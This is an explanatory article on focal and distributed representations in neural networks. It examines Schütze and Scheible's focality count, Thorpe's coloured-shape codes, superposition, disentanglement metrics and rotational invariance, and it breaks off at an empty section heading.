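# Focal and distributed representations: when one hidden unit carries a feature on its own

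## Units, features and the ways a vector can code them

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. Suppose a network for film reviews turns the sentence "a warm and very funny film" into 100 numbers. If the network can distinguish praise from complaint, those numbers must differ between positive and negative sentences. The 27th number might be high for praise and low for complaint, while the other 99 are irrelevant. Or each number might be only slightly informative, so that separating good reviews from bad takes a weighted sum of sixty of them. A representation is *focal* for a property when one number, or a few, are enough to read it, and *distributed* when reading it takes many numbers together. The term focality comes from Schütze and Scheible (2013). *Two SVDs produce more focal deep learning representations* uses 100-number vectors for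 three-word snippets of film reviews and defines focality by how many of the numbers a classifier needs. The contrast is older than the term, and "distributed" has had several meanings.

### One vector, two sets of axes

The list of numbers belongs to a *hidden layer*, a stage between the network's input and its output. Each place in the list is a *unit*, also called a dimension, and the number in that place is the unit's activation for the current input. A *feature* is a property of the input that a person can state and label, such as "is positive", "is in the past tense" or "mentions Paris". Researchers often use the word more loosely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and tentatively favour defining a feature as whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably give a unit of its own. That definition is awkward for studying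 whether features have their own units, so the plainer definition above is safer here.

A list of 100 numbers is also a point in a space with 100 axes, one per unit. These axes form a *basis*, and the same point can have different coordinates in a different basis. For example, with two units, unit 1 could be 1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, and unit 2 could be 1 for past tense and −1 for present tense. *Rotating* the axes by 45 degrees gives a new unit 1 equal to the old first number minus the old second, divided by √2, and a new unit 2 equal to the sum of the two old numbers, divided by √2.

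| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, past | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| positive, present | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| negative, past | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| negative, present | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The rotation loses no information, since it preserves the distance between every pair of sentences and turning the axes back recovers the old numbers exactly. But it makes the sentiment harder to read. Before the rotation, unit 1 alone is enough to classify all four sentences correctly. Afterwards, the best cut-off on either unit gets only three right, and classifying all four correctly requires adding the two units. The feature now lies along a diagonal *direction*, in which both numbers increase together, rather than along an axis.

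Researchers find such directions with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on hidden vectors with known labels. A linear probe multiplies each unit's value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Given both units, it scores 100% in either half of the table. A good score from a probe that uses the whole vector therefore doesn't show whether the feature was coded by one unit or by all of them. To find out, researchers have to limit which units the probe can use.

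### The definition of 1986

Most later discussion starts from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which calls the simplest scheme, one unit for each entity, a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. Both parts of this definition are necessary. Ten identical copies of a "cat" unit would represent cats with many units, but the representation would not be distributed because each copy would still stand for only one entity.

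A small network in the same chapter shows the practical difference. It learned to map 20 three-letter words to 20 arbitrary meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, each of which helped code many words. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. When Hinton and colleagues removed a middle unit, the error rate usually rose slightly for several words, whereas with one unit per word the network would have lost one word completely and kept the other 19 intact. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

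A layer can be called distributed only relative to a particular set of things it represents. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton explains that "distributed" names a many-to-many relation between two sets of things, such as concepts and units, and so needs a reference point, as the word "moving" does. This is his reply to an objection he raises for his students, that every representation must be local because every unit must represent something. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) gives the example of a well-known model of reading that has a layer with one unit for each letter in each position. That layer is local relative to letters but distributed relative to words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words.

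### Coloured shapes in four codes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised an example that Olah (2023) revisits in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic. The example has sixteen objects, made from four shapes in four colours, and each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Let the colours be red, green, blue and yellow, and the shapes circle, square, triangle and star.

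Thorpe's *local* code has sixteen units, one for each coloured shape. The code is flexible, as Olah points out, even though it looks wasteful. A unit in the next layer can respond to any set of objects by putting positive weights on those objects' units. Reading "red" from this code takes four units, the ones for red circle, red square, red triangle and red star. A linear probe can succeed by adding them up, but Olah thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this that the code has a "red" feature.

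The *semi-local* code has four colour units and four shape units, and a red circle turns on one of each, so a single unit carries "red". However, no choice of weights lets a later unit that takes a weighted sum of these units respond to red circles and green squares while ignoring red squares and green circles, because the two pairs contain the same four parts and so add up to the same total. Hinton and colleagues encountered this problem with a toy language in which *wig* and *leg* are words but *weg* and *lig* are not. Separate letter units are not enough to distinguish the words from the non-words, so some units have to stand for pairs of letters.

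In the *semi-distributed* code the colours share units with one another, and so do the shapes. Olah's version has units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Three units are enough for the four colours if the rest of the code goes like this:

| Colour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Units D, E and F do the same for circle, square, triangle and star. Identifying any colour in the table takes two units. Unit A alone, for example, narrows the colour to red or green, and unit B is needed to decide between them.

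The *highly distributed* code has only four units, whose sixteen on/off patterns are assigned to the sixteen objects in no particular order. Suppose the red objects get 0110, 1001, 0011 and 1100. Each unit is then on for two of the four red objects and six of the twelve others, so no single unit helps distinguish red objects from the rest. The red patterns also have the same average as the other twelve, so no threshold on a weighted sum of the four units can separate the two groups. Only a nonlinear classifier that uses all four units can separate them.

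| | Local | Semi-local | Semi-distributed | Highly distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1000 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 1000 | 100 100 | 0110 |
| red square | 0100 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 0100 | 100 110 | 1001 |
| green circle | 0000 1000 0000 0000 | 0100 1000 | 110 100 | 1011 |
| green square | 0000 0100 0000 0000 | 0100 0100 | 110 110 | 0100 |
| units in the code | 16 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| units needed to read "red" | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
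| units needed to read "red circle" | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The codes rank differently in the last two rows. For "red circle", the local code is the most focal. For "red", the semi-local code is the most focal, and the local code is no more focal than the highly distributed code if one only counts units. So the count depends on the feature as well as on the vector.

### How much the patterns can hold

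The standard argument for distributed codes is that they have greater capacity. With one dedicated unit per thing, N units can represent N things. If each thing is instead represented by a pattern across all the units, N on/off units can represent up to 2^N things, which is 16 for four units and more than 10^30 for a hundred. Hinton and colleagues also make the argument in terms of information. A unit that is on with probability p conveys −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits, with a maximum of one bit when the unit is on half the time. In Thorpe's local code, if all sixteen objects are equally common, each unit is on one time in sixteen and conveys about a third of a bit. In the highly distributed code, each unit conveys a full bit, so four units provide the four bits needed to identify one of the sixteen objects.

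A less obvious version of the argument concerns quantities that vary continuously, such as the position of a dot. Each unit covers a zone of the space and is on whenever the dot is inside it. With a fixed number of units, large overlapping zones locate the dot more accurately than small ones, because the code changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and a dot moving along a line crosses more edges when the zones are larger. Hinton and colleagues find that accuracy grows with n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units, r the radius of the zones and k the number of dimensions of the space. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. They call this scheme *coarse coding*.

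The 2^N figure is an upper limit, though, and it applies only when the layer represents one thing at a time. If a red circle and a green square appear together, the local code turns on two units, with no ambiguity. In the highly distributed code, combining a red circle (0110) with a red square (1001) gives 1111, which is the code for a third object. For the red circle and green square, the semi-local code turns on the units for red, green, circle and square, but the pattern doesn't show which colour goes with which shape, a difficulty known as the binding problem. Coarse coding also breaks down when many dots fall in the same zones. Whether the extra capacity is useful depends on how many things the layer must represent at once.

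### Three meanings of "distributed"

Olah argues that Thorpe's four codes do not form a single spectrum from local to distributed, although they appear to. He argues that people have used the word "distributed" for two strategies with different properties, and for a third thing that hardly counts as a strategy.

One strategy is *composition*. The semi-local code represents a red circle with two units, one for each part of the object. The other is *superposition*, which stores more features than there are units by using directions that overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it by fitting three colours into two units, with red at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2), spaced evenly around a circle. A mixture is coded as the sum of its colours, each scaled by its amount, so a dark red made of one third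 red has the same coordinates, (⅓, 0), as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If no more than two of the three colours are ever present together, the two numbers together identify the mixture. The second number alone cannot settle whether green is present, because it is 0 both for pure red and for equal parts of green and blue.

The strategies compete for the same capacity. According to Olah, m on/off units can represent only about m features if the features can combine freely, but exponentially many in m if only one occurs at a time. People who claim that distributed codes both generalise to new combinations and store far more features than units tend to attribute the benefits of two different codes to one.

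The remaining case is *rotation*, as in the example of sentiment and tense. There are no more features than units, and the features' directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the axes. Olah mentions this case only to set it aside as trivial, because the geometry is unchanged. Elhage and colleagues had already observed that a linear readout cannot distinguish such codes, even when every unit helps represent every input.

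This trivial case is central to focality. Schütze and Scheible compare two vectors that are rotations of each other and so contain the same information. One has a single unit that means "is verb", while the other needs several units for the same feature. The first is more focal, and they argue that this makes it better for classifiers that cannot combine units unless someone supplies the combinations. Superposition also affects focality, since three features cannot each have their own axis when there are only two axes. Composition alone does not make the parts less focal. For example, the semi-local code is distributed relative to whole objects, but it still represents "red" with one unit.

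Ignoring rotation would be reasonable if the axes of real networks were arbitrary, and in some layers they arguably are. Elhage and colleagues note that one could scramble the axes of a word embedding (the vector a network stores for each word), undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. This does not work for a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which they describe as having a *privileged basis*.

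De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 language models, none larger than three billion parameters. For each unit in one model, they found the best-correlated unit in another, measured the correlation on fresh sentences, and repeated the procedure after a random rotation. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all twelve pairings. They then tested how well single units track labelled features, such as grammatical well-formedness and the emotional tone of words. Random rotation lowered the match there too. However, an optimised rotation gave clearly better matches than the models' own axes did, so the models' representations are far less focal than they could be.

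## How focality is defined, and the experiment that introduced it

Schütze and Scheible proposed a way to compare how focal two representations are in a short paper for the 2013 International Conference on Learning Representations. The *focality count*, M_θ(f, R), is the smallest number of units in a representation R from which a classifier can reach accuracy θ on a classification task f, such as telling positive sentences from negative ones. R is more focal than another representation R′ if M_θ(f, R) is smaller than M_θ(f, R′).

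Their example concerns three-word snippets, or trigrams, whose middle word is either "documentary" or "special". Suppose a rule that uses only unit 27, and predicts "documentary" when its value is above 0.2, is right 99% of the time. Suppose also that adding the condition that unit 91 is below −0.1 makes the rule perfect. Then M_0.99 = 1 and M_1.00 = 2, and Schütze and Scheible would call the representation highly focal. These values don't quite fit their definition, which requires an accuracy "above" θ. Under that definition, M_0.99 would be 2, and M_1.00 would not exist because no classifier is more than 100% accurate. The example works only if the required accuracy is *at least* θ.

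The count never falls as θ rises, and it is undefined if the whole vector falls short of θ. It can also be zero. If 94% of sentences don't mention Paris, a classifier that always answers "no" is 94% accurate without using any units, so M_0.90 = 0. Adding units can't raise the count, because the old units are still available, so wide layers have an advantage over narrow ones. As with Thorpe's coloured shapes, the ranking of two representations can change with the task.

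### The same feature on one unit and on a hundred

This example shows how much a rotation can change the count. Suppose 100 independent units each follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and the feature is whether unit 1 is positive. A cut-off at zero on unit 1 always identifies the feature correctly, so the count is 1 for any θ above one half. A rotation of the axes can make the old unit 1 contribute equally to all 100 new units, so that its old value is the sum of the new values divided by 10. The new units are still independent and standard normal, but each has a correlation of only 0.1 with the old value of unit 1.

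With only m of the new units, the best guess at the old value's sign is the sign of their sum, because the remaining units are equally likely to raise or lower the total. This partial sum has a correlation of √(m/100) with the old value. Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. This is because the two variables, once rescaled, behave like the positions of one random point along two lines through the origin at an angle of arccos(ρ). The point is equally likely to lie in any direction, and the signs differ only if it lies in one of two opposite wedges, each with angle arccos(ρ). Together the wedges make up arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. Substituting √(m/100) for ρ gives an accuracy of 1 − arccos(√(m/100))/π from m units.

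| Units read | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.532 | 0.602 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.898 | 0.945 | 0.955 | 0.968 | 1 |

The rotation raises M_0.95 from 1 to 98. Half the units give only 75% accuracy, and the hundredth unit adds three percentage points. A linear probe on the whole vector still scores 100%.

### Two SVDs and a corpus of film reviews

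Schütze and Scheible wanted to rotate a representation to make it more focal, using little computation, because they expected decisions in later layers to depend on individual units. They used the *singular value decomposition*, or SVD, which finds new axes for a table of data and orders them by how much of the data lies along each. In symbols, C = USVᵀ, and the rows of US are the coordinates of the data on the new axes. Dropping the last axes compresses the data and removes some noise.

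For each word in the film reviews, Schütze and Scheible counted how often each of the 250 most frequent words occurred immediately to its left, and made a second list for the right. They gave less weight to words that occur everywhere and scaled each list, treated as a vector, to length 1. Then they drew 100,000 different trigrams, such as "tangled feelings of", and represented each one by the six lists for its three words, a total of 1,500 numbers.

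The first SVD reduced the 1,500 numbers to 100. Schütze and Scheible scaled each trigram's vector to length 1, since the absolute size of a count means little, and applied a second SVD that kept all 100 axes. Finally they scaled the vectors to length 1 again.

Without the scaling between the two SVDs, the second would return the same axes as the first, because the first already produces columns at right angles to each other, in order of size. Scaling each trigram's vector by a different amount disturbs the right angles, and the second SVD restores them. The second SVD only rotates the vectors, so they keep their length and the final scaling has no effect. The rotation also loses no information, so comparing the vectors before and after it is a fair test of focality.

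The idea of using two SVDs came from Anandkumar, Foster and colleagues (2012), who recovered the hidden topics of documents from word statistics in *A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. Their first SVD *whitens* the data, making the coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance. Whitened data stays white under any rotation, so their second SVD uses higher-order statistics, such as how often three words occur together, to choose the rotation. They note that if the hidden factors are normally distributed, many sets of axes fit the observations equally well, and no method can choose between them. Schütze and Scheible's second SVD finds the directions of greatest variation, as their first does, without using three-word statistics. Only the scaling between the two SVDs can make their axes differ.

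### Lower correlations

Schütze and Scheible first measured the correlation between each pair of units over the 100,000 trigrams. After the second SVD, the correlations were on average about a third of their former size. They took this as a sign of greater focality, reasoning that rotating a focal representation away from its axes would increase the correlations.

This is weak evidence, because the second SVD would have had low correlations whether or not its units were meaningful. An SVD always produces orthogonal columns, and orthogonal columns are correlated only to the extent that their averages differ from zero.

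Low correlation between units also cannot determine the axes. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that infinitely many transformations make the same data uncorrelated with equal variance, because data with these properties keep them under any rotation. In the 100-unit example, every correlation between units is zero both before and after the rotation, while M_0.95 goes from 1 to 98.

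If the variances differ, a rotation does create correlation. Two uncorrelated units with variances of 4 and 1 have a correlation of 0.6 after a rotation of 45 degrees. Removing the correlation recovers the directions of greatest and least variance, but the features may lie along other directions. In the earlier example, one unit carries sentiment and one carries tense, each with values of 1 or −1. If 40% of sentences are positive and past, 40% are negative and present, and each of the other two kinds makes up 10%, the units have a correlation of 0.6. An SVD removes this correlation by replacing the units with their sum and difference, suitably scaled. The best cut-off on the sum gets the sentiment right only 90% of the time, so M_0.95 for sentiment rises from 1 to 2 and the representation becomes less focal.

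### A hundred pairs of words

The other test is closer to the definition. Schütze and Scheible drew 200 words with frequencies between 25 and 250 and paired them at random. For each pair, they collected the trigrams with one of the two words in the middle, and the task was to tell which word it was. They tried every cut-off on every unit, in both directions, and recorded the accuracy of the best unit.

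| Comparison of best single units | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the second SVD, against before | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Two layers, against one | 64 | 18 | 18 |

The second SVD improved accuracy by 0.7% on average. Schütze and Scheible give no significance test for this comparison, but if ties are excluded, a split as uneven as 55 to 30 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. So the second SVD probably helped slightly.

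It is less clear what this shows about focality, because the test never computes M. Suppose the best unit scores 0.92 before the second SVD and 0.93 after it. At θ = 0.93, M is more than 1 before and 1 after, so the higher score establishes greater focality at that threshold. At θ = 0.90, M is 1 both times. At θ = 0.95, M is more than 1 both times, and the test doesn't show which value is lower.

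The order can even reverse at higher thresholds. In the earlier example with normally distributed units, the new units can also share the old unit 1 unevenly. The formula still holds if m/100 is replaced by the fraction of the old unit's variance that the chosen units contribute. If one new unit contributes 60% and the other 99 split the remaining 40% equally, the best single unit is right 78% of the time. If two units contribute half each, the best single unit is right only 75% of the time, but this even split needs only two units to reach 95%, while the uneven one needs 94.

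The accuracies are probably too high. Schütze and Scheible mention no held-out trigrams, and their description suggests that they scored each cut-off on the trigrams they had used to choose it. With 20 trigrams for each word, the best of 100 pure-noise units would score about 75% under this procedure. But the bias affects both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't explain why the second SVD scored higher more often than it scored lower.

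The two-layer result looks stronger, with a reported p-value below 0.01. In this version Schütze and Scheible first compressed the counts for each of the corpus's 20,701 distinct words to 100 numbers. They joined three of these word vectors to represent a trigram, then applied the two SVDs to the resulting 300 numbers and kept 100. But the one-layer and two-layer vectors come from different compressions that discard different information, so they aren't rotations of each other, and the two-layer vectors may contain more information about the middle word. Schütze and Scheible could have checked this with probes on all 100 units, but they report none.

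The original 1,500 numbers include the middle word's own counts, which are the same in every trigram with that word in the middle. Any count that differs between "documentary" and "special" therefore separates the two perfectly. The raw data already have M_1.00 = 1 for telling such words apart before any SVD, and no rotation or second layer can improve on that. A low focality count is evidently not enough to make a representation good.

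### How the classifier affects the count

The count depends on the task, the threshold and the axes, and also on what the classifier can compute. Scaling a unit's values or reversing their sign makes no difference if the classifier can adjust its cut-offs and weights. Schütze and Scheible's definition doesn't specify the kind of classifier, and they use two. The one in the experiment applies a single cut-off to a single unit, while the one in the "documentary" example joins two cut-offs with "and".

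Suppose a single unit is −1 for small objects, 0 for medium ones and 1 for large ones. One cut-off is enough to pick out the large objects, but picking out the medium ones takes two. A classifier that can use an interval therefore needs one unit to pick out the medium objects. A classifier limited to a single cut-off can't pick them out, so the count of units it needs is undefined. Similarly, no linear probe can pick out the red circles and green squares together in Thorpe's semi-local code. If red and green are the only colours, and circle and square the only shapes, a classifier that can combine conditions needs just the "red" unit and the "circle" unit to do so.

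Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, find an implicit ranking of classifiers in work on such representations. The simplest is a cut-off along one axis, followed by a weighted sum of all the units, then a combination of several weighted sums. They argue that how explicitly a vector codes a feature depends on what the next stage of processing does with it. Later researchers who counted units also had to choose a classifier. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, fitted normal distributions to the units to test whether the language models fastText and BERT store grammatical information in a "dispersed or focal" way.

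### Focal features and selective units

A count of 1 means that one unit is enough to read the feature. The unit may carry other features as well. Suppose a unit's value is twice the sentiment plus the tense, with both coded as 1 or −1:

| Sentence | Value of the unit |
|---|---|
| positive, past | 3 |
| positive, present | 1 |
| negative, past | −1 |
| negative, present | −3 |

Sentiment is focal because a single cut-off at zero is enough to classify it perfectly. But the unit also varies with tense, which a classifier with three cut-offs could detect, so it is not a *selective unit*, one that responds to a single feature and little else. Such mixtures are common in language models. According to *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025), a neuron that responds to tense will often also respond to some unrelated property.

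Conversely, a feature can have a selective unit without being focal. Suppose half of all sentences mention Paris, and a unit is on for a tenth of those sentences and no others. The unit is perfectly selective for Paris, but a classifier that reads only this unit is right just 55% of the time.

Schütze and Scheible thought that focality might be identical to *disentanglement*, a term they took from *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011). But Glorot and colleagues describe something closer to selectivity. In their account, the data vary because of underlying factors, such as the product under review and the reviewer's opinion of it, and disentangling is most useful if each learned unit responds to only some of these factors, perhaps one.

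Their test follows the same idea. They trained a network on unlabelled Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and obtained 5,000 units. Then they trained six classifiers to tell pairs of product categories apart and five to judge sentiment, with a penalty that made each classifier use only a minority of the units. The sentiment and product classifiers had far fewer features in common when they used the network's units than when they used the raw word features. This is evidence that the network had separated sentiment from product type, but it is only weak evidence of focality. If the network used 500 units for sentiment and none of them helped to recognise products, the separation would be perfect, but the focality count could still be in the hundreds.

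### Scoring the two directions separately

Later work on disentanglement named the two directions. Ridgeway and Mozer call a representation *modular* if each unit conveys information about at most one factor, and *compact* if each factor is associated with only one or a few units. A third property, *explicitness*, means that a simple classifier can recover the factors from the representation. The focality count combines compactness with explicitness and leaves out modularity. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) still scores the three properties separately.

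Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring Disentanglement* that perfect modularity implies perfect compactness when there are as many units as factors and every factor is represented. Perfect compactness does not imply perfect modularity, because one unit can encode two factors while another encodes none.

The DCI method, which Carbonneau and colleagues rate as the best all-round metric, measures both compactness and modularity. It fits a predictor for each factor and measures how important each unit is to the prediction. If p_j is the fraction of a factor's total importance that falls on unit j, and there are d units, the factor's compactness is 1 + Σ p_j log_d p_j, summed over the units. Compactness is 1 if a single unit has all the importance and 0 if every unit has an equal share, so the 100-unit rotation would lower it from 1 to 0. Modularity applies the same formula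 to one unit's importance across the factors, with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. If a unit is equally important for sentiment and tense, and these are the only factors, its modularity is 0, even if it is the only unit needed to predict either factor.

The SAP score from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) closely resembles the word-pair test of 2013. For a categorical factor, it finds the best cut-offs on each unit separately and records their accuracy, weighted so that rare categories count as much as common ones. Unlike the word-pair test, it then subtracts the second-best unit's score from the best unit's and averages these gaps over the factors. A high SAP score therefore requires that no other unit carry the feature nearly as well as the best one.

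Compactness scores fall when additional units carry a feature, but the focality count depends only on how few units are sufficient. Carbonneau and colleagues copied each factor onto two units in one trial and four in another. The SAP score was 0 both times. DCI's compactness, measured with a random forest (a predictor that combines many decision trees), was 0.7 with two copies and 0.4 with four. The focality count would be 1 in both trials, since any one of the copies is enough.

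Compactness isn't always desirable, and some of the objections to it also apply to focality. Ridgeway and Mozer exclude compactness from their definition of disentanglement. Their example is an object's orientation, from 0 to 360 degrees. If a single unit represents the angle, 1 degree and 359 degrees are far apart, although the two orientations are almost the same. Two units representing the sine and cosine keep them close together. Carbonneau and colleagues add that a factor such as a speaker's identity consists of many simpler factors and has no natural place on a single axis.

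Carbonneau and colleagues disagree most sharply with Schütze and Scheible about rotation. Rotating a perfectly disentangled representation leaves its factors independent but lowers its scores on existing metrics. Carbonneau and colleagues consider this a defect and think a good metric should find the right axes for the representation before scoring it. By that standard, the 100-unit example is equally disentangled before and after its rotation, although the number of units needed for 95% accuracy goes from 1 to 98.

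## Why a feature on one unit is easier to use

Whether rotating a vector matters depends on what uses it afterwards. Schütze and Scheible point out that rotation makes no difference to the classifiers people usually applied to word vectors like theirs, such as the support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes of points. They wanted focal vectors for deep networks, partly for two practical reasons. Many classifiers can't use a conjunction of several units unless someone supplies it as a separate input. Some networks also keep only the maximum of each unit over a sentence, which helps only if the unit means something by itself. They don't test either claim in their experiments, but both are easy to check on small examples.

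### Conjunctions and weighted sums

A conjunction is a rule whose conditions must all hold, like the two cut-offs in the "documentary" example. A rotation turns a one-unit feature into a weighted sum, not a conjunction, as it did with sentiment in the 45-degree example. A linear classifier can recover that sum exactly without an extra input.

Linear classifiers have trouble with some combinations of features, but not because of rotation. They can detect that two on/off units are both on by adding their values and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5. But they can't pick out the red circles and green squares in Thorpe's semi-local code, even though that code is as focal as possible for colours and shapes.

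The argument does hold for classifiers such as *decision trees*, which make a series of comparisons, each between one unit and a cut-off. Suppose two independent units are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the feature is whether their sum is positive. The boundary between the classes is a diagonal line across the square of possible values, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase. If the tree divides the square into k equal vertical strips and makes one cut in each, it misclassifies 1/(4k) of the points. To be right 99% of the time, it needs 25 strips and 49 cuts in all. If one unit held the sum, a single cut would classify every point correctly.

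### Taking the maximum over windows

The argument about maxima is stronger, because a rotation can destroy information when only the maxima are kept. The networks slide a window of k words along a sentence of n words, which gives n − k + 1 windows, and turn each window into a vector. They then keep each unit's highest value across all windows and classify the sentence from these maxima.

This example uses four-word windows and two units. The sentiment unit is 1 for praise, −1 for complaint and 0 for neither. The tense unit is 1 for a past verb, −1 for a present verb and 0 if there is no verb. The last two columns show the same vectors after the 45-degree rotation.

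| Window | Sentiment | Tense | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a warm and very | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| warm and very funny | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| and very funny film | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| maximum | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| critics saw what the | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| saw what the public | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| what the public sees | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
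| maximum | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With the focal units, the maxima distinguish the sentence of praise from the neutral one. With the rotated units, both sentences have maxima of (0.71, 0.71), so no classifier can tell them apart. The neutral sentence's two maxima come from different windows, so their sum no longer gives the sentiment of any window. A linear classifier could have undone the rotation before the maximum was taken, but not after.

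A focal unit also needs the right sign. The maximum keeps only each unit's highest value, so the tense maximum of 1 for the second sentence hides its present-tense verb. An SVD doesn't determine the sign of its axes, and if it made a unit low for praise, the maximum would come from the sentence's least favourable window. The whole problem disappears if the network can train a layer between the window vectors and the maximum, because that layer can learn to rotate the axes, so the argument applies mainly to fixed vectors.

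### Learners that ignore the axes

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, defines the class of learners for which focality makes no difference. These learners are *rotationally invariant*, which means that rotating all the training examples and a test example in the same way never changes the prediction for that test example.

Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. If the inputs and the weights rotate together, this sum stays the same, so the fit to the data doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Only the penalty that discourages large weights can. The *L2* penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and the *L1* penalty adds up their absolute values. If a feature sits on one unit, a weight of 1 on that unit is enough, and both penalties equal 1. If a rotation spreads the feature evenly over 100 units,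 the equivalent weights are 0.1 on each, so the L2 penalty is still 1 but the L1 penalty is 10. Training with an L1 penalty therefore favours the focal solution when there is one, while training with an L2 penalty favours neither.

| Learner | Does a rotation of the units matter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with no penalty or an L2 penalty | no | sums and squared lengths survive rotation |
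| Support vector machine with the usual kernels | no | it uses only lengths and inner products |
| Network with a fully connected first layer, trained by plain gradient descent | no | the first-layer weights rotate with the inputs |
| Logistic regression with an L1 penalty | yes | the sum of absolute weights changes |
| Decision tree with one unit per question | yes | each cut follows an axis |
| Naive Bayes | yes | it treats each unit as separate evidence |

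*A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) gives the proof for the neural network entry. Each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and gradient descent changes its weights by adding multiples of the input vectors. Rotating the inputs therefore rotates these changes too. If the random starting weights have no preferred direction, the weights stay rotated in step with the inputs throughout training, so the rest of the network receives the same sums as it would without the rotation.

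This is a problem for Schütze and Scheible, who wanted focal vectors specifically for deep networks. A fully connected layer trained this way would learn equally well from their vectors before and after the second SVD. Later layers may come to depend on single units, but they don't need them to learn.

### How many examples a learner needs

For learners that depend on the axes, the gain from a focal feature can be large. Ng measures it in training examples, for the case where only a few of n inputs matter. A hidden vector would fit this case if each underlying factor had its own unit and each task involved only some of the factors. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) hypothesises that each task depends on a subset of the factors.

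Ng's positive result is for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, where the learner chooses the penalty's strength using held-out examples. It assumes that the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that some set of weights predicts well with only r nonzero weights, none larger than K. With n inputs, the number of examples that is enough to do nearly as well grows as log n times a polynomial in r, K and the required precision. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 doubles log n.

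The negative result applies to every rotationally invariant learner. For any error rate ε below 1/8, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first input exceeds a cut-off, but the learner needs a number of examples proportional to n/ε, where n is the number of inputs, to reach that error rate reliably. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by a hundred.

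Ng's proof starts from an earlier result in learning theory, that some rules based on a weighted sum of n inputs require n examples to learn. Ng rotates one of these problems so that the weighted sum becomes the first input. The learner treats all directions alike, so the rotation doesn't change its predictions. It therefore needs as many examples as before, even though a single input now determines the answer.

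That is a worst case, so it doesn't show that invariant learners do badly on ordinary data. Ng therefore also ran simulations with 100 training examples, normally distributed inputs and one relevant input. As the number of inputs rose to 1,000, the error with the L1 penalty stayed very low, while the error with the L2 penalty quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Without noise, the gap closes once there are more examples than inputs, because ordinary linear regression can then identify the relevant input exactly. But Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, prove that a gap remains if the labels are noisy. With d inputs, m training examples per input and noise of variance σ², any rotationally invariant learner has an average error of at least about σ²/(σ² + m) when the inputs favour no direction. Some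 learners that depend on the axes have an error smaller by a factor of roughly d/log d. One of them is a "spindly" network, which replaces each first-layer weight with the product of two weights. Large weights then grow faster than small ones, so the network tends to rely on only a few inputs.

They also tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. A fully connected network and a spindly one both classified 85% of the pictures correctly. When the researchers added one pixel of noise for every real pixel, the spindly network stayed at 85% and the fully connected one fell to 71%. So the problem can arise with real data, whose inputs do favour some directions.

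Many people train networks with optimisers such as Adam, which do depend on the axes because they adapt the step size for each weight separately. But this doesn't give focal inputs an advantage. On simple linear problems, Warmuth and colleagues found that Adam and a similar method, Adagrad, are biased away from solutions that use few inputs and learn the noise before the signal.

### Rotating tables of data

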